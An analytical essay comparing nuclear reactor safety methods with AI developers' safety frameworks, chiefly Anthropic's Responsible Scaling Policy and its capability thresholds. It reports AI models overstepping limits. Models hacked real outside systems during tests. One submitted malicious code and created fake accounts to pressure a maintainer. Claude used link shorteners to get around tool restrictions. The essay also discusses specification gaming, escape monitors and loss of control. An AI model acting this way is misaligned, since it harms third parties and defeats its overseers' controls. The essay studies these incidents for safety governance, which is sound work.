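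The other reply is to have someone argue the opposite. OpenAI's dissent report does this, and some researchers propose a full "risk case" alongside every safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history does not show that the two would work badly together. A more serious worry about OpenAI's version is that the dissenter works for the same company and may share the training team's assumptions.

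There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but people who write safety cases for a living may have the same bias.

### What a reviewer can hold on to

A safety case can include elements of each of the other approaches. A developer can use a fixed test in it, as deterministic analysts do, and describe how likely each step towards disaster is, as probabilistic analysts do. A reviewer can ask for both, as US nuclear regulators do.

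But the developer chooses the claims and how to support them, so the reviewer has less to enforce. A submarine inspector can reject a weld because it has no record, even if the shipyard argues that the weld is sound. A regulator with a risk estimate can change an input, repeat the calculation and see whether the total still meets the limit. A reviewer who thinks Claim 6 should be rated "somewhat unlikely" instead of "somewhat likely" has no rule for working out how the overall rating should change. The reviewer must decide whether the whole argument is convincing, and how convincing it has to be depends on the legal standard of proof, if there is one.

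A reviewer who reads a structured safety argument learns which claims matter most. A passed capability test does not reveal whether the model may still be dangerous for reasons the test doesn't cover. Anthropic's report, by contrast, identifies the absence of covert capabilities as an assumption on which much else depends. A reviewer could ask the company to state in advance which test results would make it withdraw Claim 1, the most important step in the argument, and what it would then stop doing. An outsider could enforce that commitment.

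## Do AI capability thresholds work like design-basis criteria?

The safeguard standard that applies once a model crosses a capability threshold is the part of an AI safety framework that most resembles a reactor's design basis. Like a design basis, the threshold itself replaces an open-ended judgement about risk with a criterion set in advance. But finding that a model has crossed it doesn't show whether the company's safeguards would stop an attack.

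### The elements compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is a good test case because it paired capability thresholds with required safeguards, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). One threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop most attackers other than states from stealing its weights.

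| Reactor analysis | Closest counterpart in the 2025 policy | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed event: the largest pipe breaks | Threat models that describe the attacker, the method and the harm | Partial |
| Acceptance criterion: cladding stays at or below 2,200 °F | Attackers are "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently | Weak, with no measurable limit |
| Pessimistic assumptions: 102 per cent power, extra heat | Testers remove the model's safety training and give it tools an attacker might have | Close, but applied to a different question |
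| Single-failure criterion | Several layers of defence, with no test of what happens when one is missing | Absent |
| Licence condition | Voluntary policy that the company can revise | Weak |

Anthropic's policy required pessimistic testing. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or talk the model out of its refusals, so they looked for dangerous abilities with those protections removed. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic did not always meet this standard. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model answer several times and keeping the best attempt.

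Reactor analysts, however, make pessimistic assumptions about the accident itself, then check whether the emergency cooling would still be adequate. Anthropic made most of its pessimistic assumptions when measuring how dangerous the model was. For testing the safeguards, the policy called for assuming attackers with "realistic" access and resources.

The policy also did not specify how many hours testers should spend on those tests, what access they should have or how many successful attacks would count as failure. Anthropic's reason was that the right pass mark depends on other defences, such as how quickly staff notice and fix a weakness. That is a fair point, but reactor designers face the same difficulty, since a plant with strong containment can tolerate more fuel damage, and regulators still set a measurable limit on cladding temperature.

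The 2025 policy did not require the remaining safeguards to be good enough if one failed. This matters because Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations for almost a year. Under a single-failure rule, the company would have had to show beforehand that its other safeguards were good enough without them. Safety planners outside nuclear engineering also set such goals. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example.

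The situation described in the last row of the table is starting to change. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California's SB 53 law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic handles its duties under such laws in separate compliance documents, so the law may do little to enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy itself.

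### Sorting models by how dangerous they are

The weak matches suggest comparing capability thresholds with hazard categories instead. The US Department of Energy assigns its nuclear facilities to such categories, largely according to how much radioactive material they hold. A facility in a higher category needs a more thorough safety analysis, but the category is not evidence that the facility is safe. Laboratory biosafety levels work similarly, requiring stricter containment for more dangerous microbes. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on them.

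Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as one model in two forms, fits this reading well. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, kept its predecessor's biological safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, which is limited to vetted users, has more permissive ones. The two forms share a rating because the rating describes the underlying model, much as an inventory describes what is in a building. Whether either form is safe enough depends on its users and safeguards, which the rating does not cover.

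The comparison has limits. Inspectors can measure a stock of plutonium, but testers have to infer a model's abilities, and Anthropic held its judgement about new weapons "with some uncertainty". The definitions of AI thresholds also include parts of a threat model, whereas a quantity of plutonium is defined without reference to what else a thief could obtain. Anthropic's current threshold for new weapons assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if, with its help, the team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists, as it would have needed to if only the AI models of 2023 existed.

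The design-basis part of the 2025 policy was its security standard, which listed the attackers Anthropic had to be able to stop. They included criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes using broad, untargeted methods. States that specifically targeted Anthropic were outside the standard, as were about ten other groups with comparable resources. The standard closely resembled the NRC's design-basis threat.

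It also matters who writes the list. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It reasoned that the main biological danger required many people to have an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for defeating the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic was defining the threat it had to defend against.

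A regulator who accepts the hazard-category reading would therefore treat a crossed threshold as the start of the safety analysis. The company would still have to name the attacks its safeguards must defeat and show that the safeguards defeat them.

### What follows from crossing a threshold today

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. A page Anthropic updated on 2 December still listed Version 3.4 as current.

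| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Extend such safeguards to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five levels |
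| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automation of research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, and published reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious employees and the models themselves |

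The plans are of very different kinds. An inspector could check whether the filters for known weapons are at least as robust as the original filters. At the misalignment threshold, the company promises to describe the danger, and it expects to meet the industry standard but does not guarantee it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie safeguards to levels of ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for abilities that could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and requires adequate safeguards before release. Its "Critical" level covers abilities that could create "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", and requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI has since rated its GPT-6 models "Critical" for cyberattacks.

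Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the February 2025 version, one such level was the ability to cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Few capability thresholds are this measurable. But the number describes how dangerous the model is, and its release depended on whether a body within the company found the safety case adequate.

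### From an implied pause to "strong arguments"

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, was closer to a fixed rule. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and the company promised to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the promise always had an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

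That second version, in October 2024, also required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic said fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. The revision also dropped a numerical buffer between test results and the threshold, and downgraded one threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to a "checkpoint" that only prompted further tests. Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level originally considered, did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

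By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were well short of one of its capability thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do with an earlier release. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed this threshold and kept only a higher one for research.

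Version 3.0 also removed the implied pause and stopped specifying safety levels for future models. Developers should instead make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. It gave two main reasons:

- The overall danger depends on every developer. If the careful ones paused, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier.
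- Lists of controls for abilities that do not exist yet had proved "overly rigid".

A third reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, although the company had always been free to revise the policy.

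Williams and Freund were among those who initially reacted badly, because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought governments would have believed a warning that came with a pause, since pausing would have been a real sacrifice for Anthropic. A published report in which the company admitted high risk and defended the release anyway would attract much less attention. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports, and noted that Anthropic would still largely be judging its own progress. On reflection they became more positive, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and partly because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

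Their argument for honesty is persuasive as a judgement of Anthropic's options. In making it, they also concede that the earlier thresholds did not bind the company as a design basis binds a reactor operator. The incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold has been reached is a serious problem, but removing the consequences of doing so is only one way to deal with it. Reactor operators would also save money by finding that their plants met every limit, which is one reason the NRC reviews their calculations. Anthropic accepts the case for independent review across the industry, writing in its policy that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

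### A threshold met by forecast

The research threshold that Anthropic kept was the first real test of the new arrangement. A model could meet it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that was plausibly caused in large part by automated research and likely to lead to even faster progress.

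Doubling here means making two years' worth of progress in one year. In the policy's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each year, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI.

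On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. On 10 November, the company announced that it had met the threshold, in the *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed for its planned sale of shares. As quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the filing based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models.

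In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The system card is consistent with the later document because it concerns a single model, while the later document concerns a trend across models. But a regulator who asked only whether the newest model had met the threshold would have received a reassuring answer.

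Counting expectations adds a kind of safety margin, because a rule that waited for confirmation instead of acting on a forecast could come into force too late. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that produced it is finished, and Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had failed to recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check the finding. METR had already calculated that figures in the unredacted August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, while the public statement said only that it was "less than a factor of 2". Under the policy's illustrative baseline, 1.97 corresponds to a 76-fold yearly gain and 2 to an 81-fold gain, a difference too small for anyone to measure with confidence. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed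 the threshold by mid-July. In that dispute, a reviewer could at least examine existing data. Zinner points out that the November finding depends on forecasts, and that Anthropic's redactions had prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

Anthropic has also revised the threshold twice since February. In July it specified that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

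Meeting the threshold triggers the company's plan for automated research, though some of that work was already done. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished building an automated system for attacking its safeguards on 6 October. It had aimed for the system to match or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders it rewards for finding weaknesses. According to the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of the finding.

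Stronger duties apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross this same threshold. If Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report covering such a model, it must send the report to an outside reviewer. Since the finding was about future models, Anthropic could reasonably hold that no current model triggers this duty. Anthropic must also delay development or release in some circumstances, including when it is about to develop a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors. The policy requires no delay if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind.

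On 30 November the company nevertheless paused general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. The policy expressly allows the company to pause even when it is not required to. A voluntary pause may reduce risk as much as a compulsory one, but the company can decide when to end it.

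### How the company frameworks score

Some companies' frameworks are much vaguer than Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve their scores considerably without new science.

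Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders find it hard to notice when standards fall if a company has not stated its tolerance.

These scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and the criteria come from a framework that SaferAI itself helped to develop. A low score on risk tolerance does not by itself disqualify a threshold as a design-basis criterion, since the 2,200 °F limit contains no probability of harm either. That limit does set a measurable condition, however, and Stelling and colleagues found such conditions missing too, whether in numbers or in words.

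### Turning a threshold into a design-basis criterion

A true design-basis criterion for AI would apply once a model had crossed the capability threshold. The regulator would assume that a particular attack takes place, set a measurable limit on its success, and require the safeguards to keep within that limit even if any one of them failed. The company would need permission to change the test.

For a model that can help with known biological weapons, the assumed attacker might be a biology graduate who spends 100 hours trying to get a usable method for making one of several listed agents. Testers would first identify the single safeguard whose loss would weaken the system most and switch it off. They would then run 150 such attempts, and the model would pass only if independent experts judged that none had produced a usable method. These numbers are invented, but an inspector could check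 each one.

The test would take 15,000 hours, or about eight people working for a year. By the earlier calculation, a clean result would still show only that the safeguards stop about 98 per cent of such attacks. Automated attackers like those Anthropic has built could make many more attempts at a lower cost, but experts would first have to establish that automated attacks are a fair substitute for human ones.

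Anthropic's complaint about rigidity would apply to this test too. New methods of attack could make it out of date within months, and a company might train its filters to pass the listed cases while missing similar ones. More fundamentally, the regulator would have to choose the test's limit partly by judgement. For the reactor rule, engineers heated and quenched real cladding to learn roughly where it becomes too brittle to hold together, but no comparable experiment can show how many successful attacks on a filter a society can tolerate before someone builds a weapon.

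## Can the dangers of a general-purpose model be listed in advance?

A test of an AI model's safeguards covers only dangers that somebody has already named. Deterministic and probabilistic analysis both have this limit because they start from a list of dangers. If a danger is not on the list, deterministic analysts don't test for it and probabilistic analysts don't include it in their risk estimates.

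### Why a reactor's list can end

A nuclear plant has one purpose, to turn heat into electricity, and almost all the harm it can do comes from its radioactive material. That material escapes only if the fuel overheats or something breaches the barriers around it. The fuel overheats only if it produces too much heat or loses too much cooling. Engineers can trace each possibility to particular pumps, pipes, power supplies and human mistakes. Physics also limits how bad each event can be. The worst possible pipe break is one that goes right through the pipe, and after shutdown the fuel gives off only the heat of its radioactive decay.

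Analysts still miss things, as Three Mile Island and Fukushima showed. In both accidents the fuel lost its cooling. Engineers had studied that danger for decades, but they had missed or underrated a way it could happen.

A general-purpose model has no comparable limits. Its users decide what to do with it after release, and the harm could be a poisoning, a flaw in a hospital's software or an attack on a bank. These harms have no common step that engineers could watch for or prevent, as they can with the overheating of fuel in a reactor.

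### Three objections to a fixed list

Touzet and colleagues give three reasons why a fixed list of design-basis accidents would not work for advanced AI. One is that people can use the models in countless fields, and new models can have abilities that nobody predicted. A list that is complete this year might not be next year. The range of actual misuse is already wide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and "distillation" (training another model on Claude's answers). Only biological misuse corresponds directly to a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, partly because the policy is meant to cover only catastrophic risks.

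Another reason is that models can find ways around safety rules. In specification gaming, for example, a model satisfies the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose. A model may adapt to a restriction, unlike a broken pipe, which does not adapt to the emergency pumps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. In other cases it reached data that a website had placed behind a fee or an access token. The effects were minimal, but an analyst who had marked "model requests a forbidden page" as blocked would have been wrong.

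The third reason is that nobody can directly test some catastrophes, such as humans losing control of a model. Engineers can heat a piece of cladding until it fails, but they cannot let a model escape human control to find out whether the safeguards would stop it. Touzet and colleagues add that it is hard to know which observable behaviour would indicate that such a catastrophe was becoming likely. This reason differs from the other two because loss of control is already on many lists, and the difficulty is in setting an acceptance criterion for it.

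### What a missing scenario does to a probability

Probabilistic analysts add up the probabilities of the sequences they have listed, so they in effect give any sequence they missed a probability of zero. Suppose the listed sequences for a model total 1 in 10,000 per year, and the analysts have missed one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. The true total is then eleven times the reported one.

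Analysts can add an entry for dangers they haven't thought of. Anthropic did something similar in an August report, which allowed for dangers outside its eight routes to catastrophe. The report also includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a numbered claim in its safety argument, so a reviewer can at least challenge it. But the risk from unlisted dangers is hard to estimate. The nuclear industry can check how often reactors have behaved unexpectedly over decades of operation, while an AI developer may replace a model within months.

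Past frequencies also go out of date. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an analyst who treats each phishing attack as an independent event, even though an attacker who has failed 100 times has learned something from those failures. In an invented example, if each of 200 attempts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent. If the attacker's growing skill doubles the chance per attempt after every 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 53 per cent.

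Because the list of possible dangers is endless, Touzet and colleagues propose concentrating on the scenarios that contribute most to the total risk, and revising the risk model as incidents and test results come in. A probabilistic model suits this approach better than a design-basis list does. An analyst can add a sequence in an afternoon, while a regulator may need years to change a rule, though neither change comes in time to prevent the accident that prompted it.

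### How Anthropic's list changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, changed the list of dangers it covered. It added sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. It also divided chemical and biological weapons into known and new ones. Williams and Freund point out that the policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with all references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only an ability under "active assessment". Anthropic gave no reason for the removals, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may have thought these dangers unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

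In April Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it for defence. The company said the model was too good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws, according to Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for this danger, even though the danger led to one of its most important safety decisions of the year.

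Anthropic can reply that it noticed the danger and acted anyway. It also says in the policy that it considers non-catastrophic risks important and deals with them in other policies. This is a fair defence of the company's conduct, but an outsider relying only on the policy's list could not have demanded the restriction. The July version still has no threshold for hacking, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU's Code of Practice all include cyberattacks. When Anthropic (2026) launched a programme in October to help defenders secure critical infrastructure and open-source software, it said that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

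The definition of a danger can change even when the danger stays on the list. In February, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons referred to damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July, damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough, and the test had become whether a model could replace scarce human experts.

The addition of sabotage is evidence in favour of lists, because two warnings came before the disclosures of summer 2026. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot assessment of the risk that its models' own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe, excluding harm that people caused deliberately. In April 2026, Verma and Tkeshelashvili argued that policymakers should treat Mythos Preview as a problem of control as well as misuse.

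### What happened during the tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Their cyber safeguards were off, as is standard in tests of hacking ability.

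Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts. Staff found it in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 after asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. This time the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to the institute, the model submitted malicious code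 to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

Anthropic's published threat models covered these events only in part. Its policy's threshold for misaligned models concerned sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes the related threat model as covering models that tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. A model that attacks a stranger's server during a badly configured test fits neither description well. Anthropic nevertheless cited its own incidents when it raised its misalignment rating.

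OpenAI had also disclosed that its models reached real systems during safety testing. Hacking ability was already on OpenAI's list, but below the "Critical" level its framework required safeguards only by the time of release, not during testing. The companies had considered dangerous hackers and disobedient models, but the incidents combined a capable model with an ordinary mistake in setting up a test.

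### Limiting the damage whatever the cause

Engineers can deal with an incomplete list of dangers by limiting consequences instead of predicting causes. A containment building holds in radioactive gas whether a broken pipe or a confused operator caused the fuel to melt. AI developers can likewise isolate a model so that they don't have to foresee every reason it might misbehave.

After its incidents, Anthropic built a system that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

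These measures would probably have prevented several of the incidents, but only if the isolation had worked. Anthropic's testing partner had meant to isolate its environment, and a later check of Anthropic's own recent tests found further configuration errors that models had used, though without compromising any outside system. Isolation also helps little once a model is on sale, because most of what a public model produces is text that goes straight to a user, and isolating the model doesn't contain harmful advice.

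### Searching for hazards systematically

A second reply is that the lists are poor because companies have not looked for hazards methodically. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius tried one such method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work on accidents and is used in aviation, rail and car-making. STPA assumes that accidents come from inadequate control of a whole system, including its people, and not only from broken parts.

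The analysis has four stages. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, carry it out wrongly, do it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

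Mylius applied this to an imaginary AI agent doing research inside an AI company, with access to the company's code and a web browser. The loss to avoid was the theft of intellectual property, and the hazard was the agent sending sensitive data outside. The results included several weaknesses in the surrounding organisation:

- Staff wait too long to shut the agent down after it tries to send out data.
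- A human auditor approves a malicious piece of work.
- An instruction to clear the agent's memory fails, so information carries over between tasks.
- The agent stores notes to itself in ordinary files, which has the same effect.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. The study shows that STPA produces plausible causes, but it did not compare them with those a good workshop would have found. The analysis also started from an existing threat model with 18 hazards and examined one of them closely. It therefore found new ways a known danger could arise, but did not address the harder problem of finding dangers that nobody has named.

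The study also left out testing before deployment, the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened. The method could have covered it. If analysts had listed "disconnect the test from the internet" as a control action, they would first have asked what happens if nobody does it. That example relies on hindsight, so a Google trial is better evidence. Two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to the reliability of a service. Mylius reports that earlier knowledge of the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

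### Narrowing what a model may do

Developers can also give a model a narrower purpose, closer to a reactor's. An agent that can read only one set of files and has no internet access can do far fewer kinds of harm than one with a browser, so analysts have a much better chance of listing them. Anthropic instead restricted who could use Mythos Preview, which reduces misuse but does not prevent accidents by legitimate users, such as testers.

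Narrowing a general-purpose model removes some of the generality people buy it for. Developers also have to enforce the limits outside the model, because a model may work around a restriction on its tools, as Claude did with link shorteners. Narrowing is most promising for agents inside companies, where the developer controls the computers, and least promising for public chatbots.

### A record of predictions and surprises

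Evidence could help settle whether a model's dangers can be listed in advance. Before using or releasing a model, each developer could deposit with an independent body a dated list of dangers and the ways they could come about. That body would later compare every serious incident and near miss with the list. Developers would have to report them all, since a company that chose which to disclose could make its list look more complete than it was.

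| Result | Example from 2025–26 | What a high share would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Danger and route both listed | People try to misuse Claude for biology | The list is good, and safeguards need attention |
| Danger listed, route missed | Anthropic's biological filters do not run on contractors' chats | Developers should search for routes with methods such as STPA |
| Danger missed | Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking when it restricts Mythos Preview | Developers should rely more on isolation and narrower uses |

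The examples are rough classifications, and the last is a decision rather than an accident. The trend in the share of missed dangers matters most. If that share fell over several generations of models, the lists would be becoming more complete. But a design-basis list could only ever be a minimum if each generation brought new kinds of danger at the same rate.

Developers could estimate earlier how many dangers they have missed by having two teams make lists separately. Suppose one team finds 20 dangers, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's dangers. If it also found half of all dangers, there are about 30 in total, and the two teams, which found 25 between them, have missed about 5. Teams with the same training would tend to overlook the same dangers, so the true number missed would probably be higher.

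A good record would also take time to become convincing. Even if all of the first 20 incidents were on the lists, the true share of unlisted incidents could plausibly be as high as one in seven. Nearly all of the 20 would be small, and a developer that predicts small accidents well may still have failed to list one that could kill thousands of people.

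## Worst-case bounds or best estimates in capability testing

For each danger on the list, testers can look for an upper bound, the most that anyone could get the model to do, or for a best estimate of what likely users would achieve with it. Nuclear engineers faced the same choice when they calculated how hot a reactor's fuel would get after a pipe break. In the 1970s US rules required a pessimistic calculation, and since 1988 they have also allowed a realistic one.

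### How pessimistic assumptions hid the real accident

The pessimistic method, Appendix K, requires much more than the raised power level and extra heat from fission products. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the analyst must assume that there is always enough steam to feed the chemical reaction that heats the cladding. The analyst must also assume that the reactor's main pumps are jammed if that makes the core hotter, and that they spin freely otherwise. While the emergency water refills the core at less than an inch per second, the analyst may count only on steam to cool the fuel.

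Each assumption is defensible alone, but together they describe an accident that will almost never happen. Suppose an analyst sets each of five independent inputs so pessimistically that the true value has only a 5 per cent chance of being worse. The chance that all five true values are at least that bad is 0.05⁵, about 3 in 10 million. The calculated temperature is then almost certainly too high.

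When the NRC changed the rule, it explained in the Federal Register (1988) that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than those calculated with Appendix K. Because the method did not accurately predict plant behavior, it could also lead to poorer cooling systems and operating procedures. Operators need to know when the core will dry out and how fast it will refill, and a calculation that by design leaves out some of the cooling water gets this timing wrong.

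The assumption that looks worst may not produce the worst result. *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) reports simulations of breaks between 3 and 8 inches across in a typical reactor, including the rare case in which only the low-pressure emergency pumps work. In that case the smallest break gave the hottest cladding, probably because a small break lowers the pressure slowly and these pumps can't inject water until the pressure has fallen.

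In 1983 NRC staff decided to let companies use statistics to relax pessimistic assumptions that the rules did not require. The 1988 rule allowed a realistic calculation throughout, if the analyst estimated its uncertainty. The limits of 2,200 °F and 17 per cent oxidation stayed the same. Operators could also keep using Appendix K indefinitely, because the NRC thought large pipe breaks were so unlikely that the choice of method hardly affected the risk to the public.

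### Why 59 runs are enough

In a best-estimate-plus-uncertainty calculation, the analyst draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times to get a spread of peak temperatures. The usual standard, which engineers call 95/95, is 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of possible outcomes stay below the limit.

The number of runs follows from a short argument. Let T be the temperature that exactly 95 per cent of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows T, but each random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below it, so *n* independent runs all fall below it with probability 0.95ⁿ. The analyst wants this probability to be no more than 5 per cent, because the hottest run will then reach or exceed T at least 95 per cent of the time:

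0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

If the hottest of 59 runs stays below 2,200 °F, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of possible outcomes do too. Fifty-eight runs would be too few, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051, slightly above the 0.05 allowed, while 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

This result, known as Wilks' formula, holds for any number of varying inputs and any shape of temperature distribution. The analyst therefore avoids the arbitrary choice between similar curves that troubled Hansson. But the 95 per cent confidence accounts only for chance in the random sampling. An error in the simulation, or input ranges that are too narrow, would affect all 59 runs.

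Realistic calculations usually still assume pessimistic equipment failures. Yu and colleagues relaxed that assumption too, by weighting each combination of working pumps by its probability. With only the low-pressure pumps working, the cladding exceeded a deliberately strict limit of 600 °C in about one case in six. But this situation made up only 0.12 per cent of the accidents that the plant's risk assessment had counted as successfully cooled, so the chance of exceeding the limit across all those accidents was about 2 in 10,000. An engineer could use the one-in-six figure to decide whether the low-pressure pumps are adequate alone, and the 2-in-10,000 figure to decide whether improving them is worth the money.

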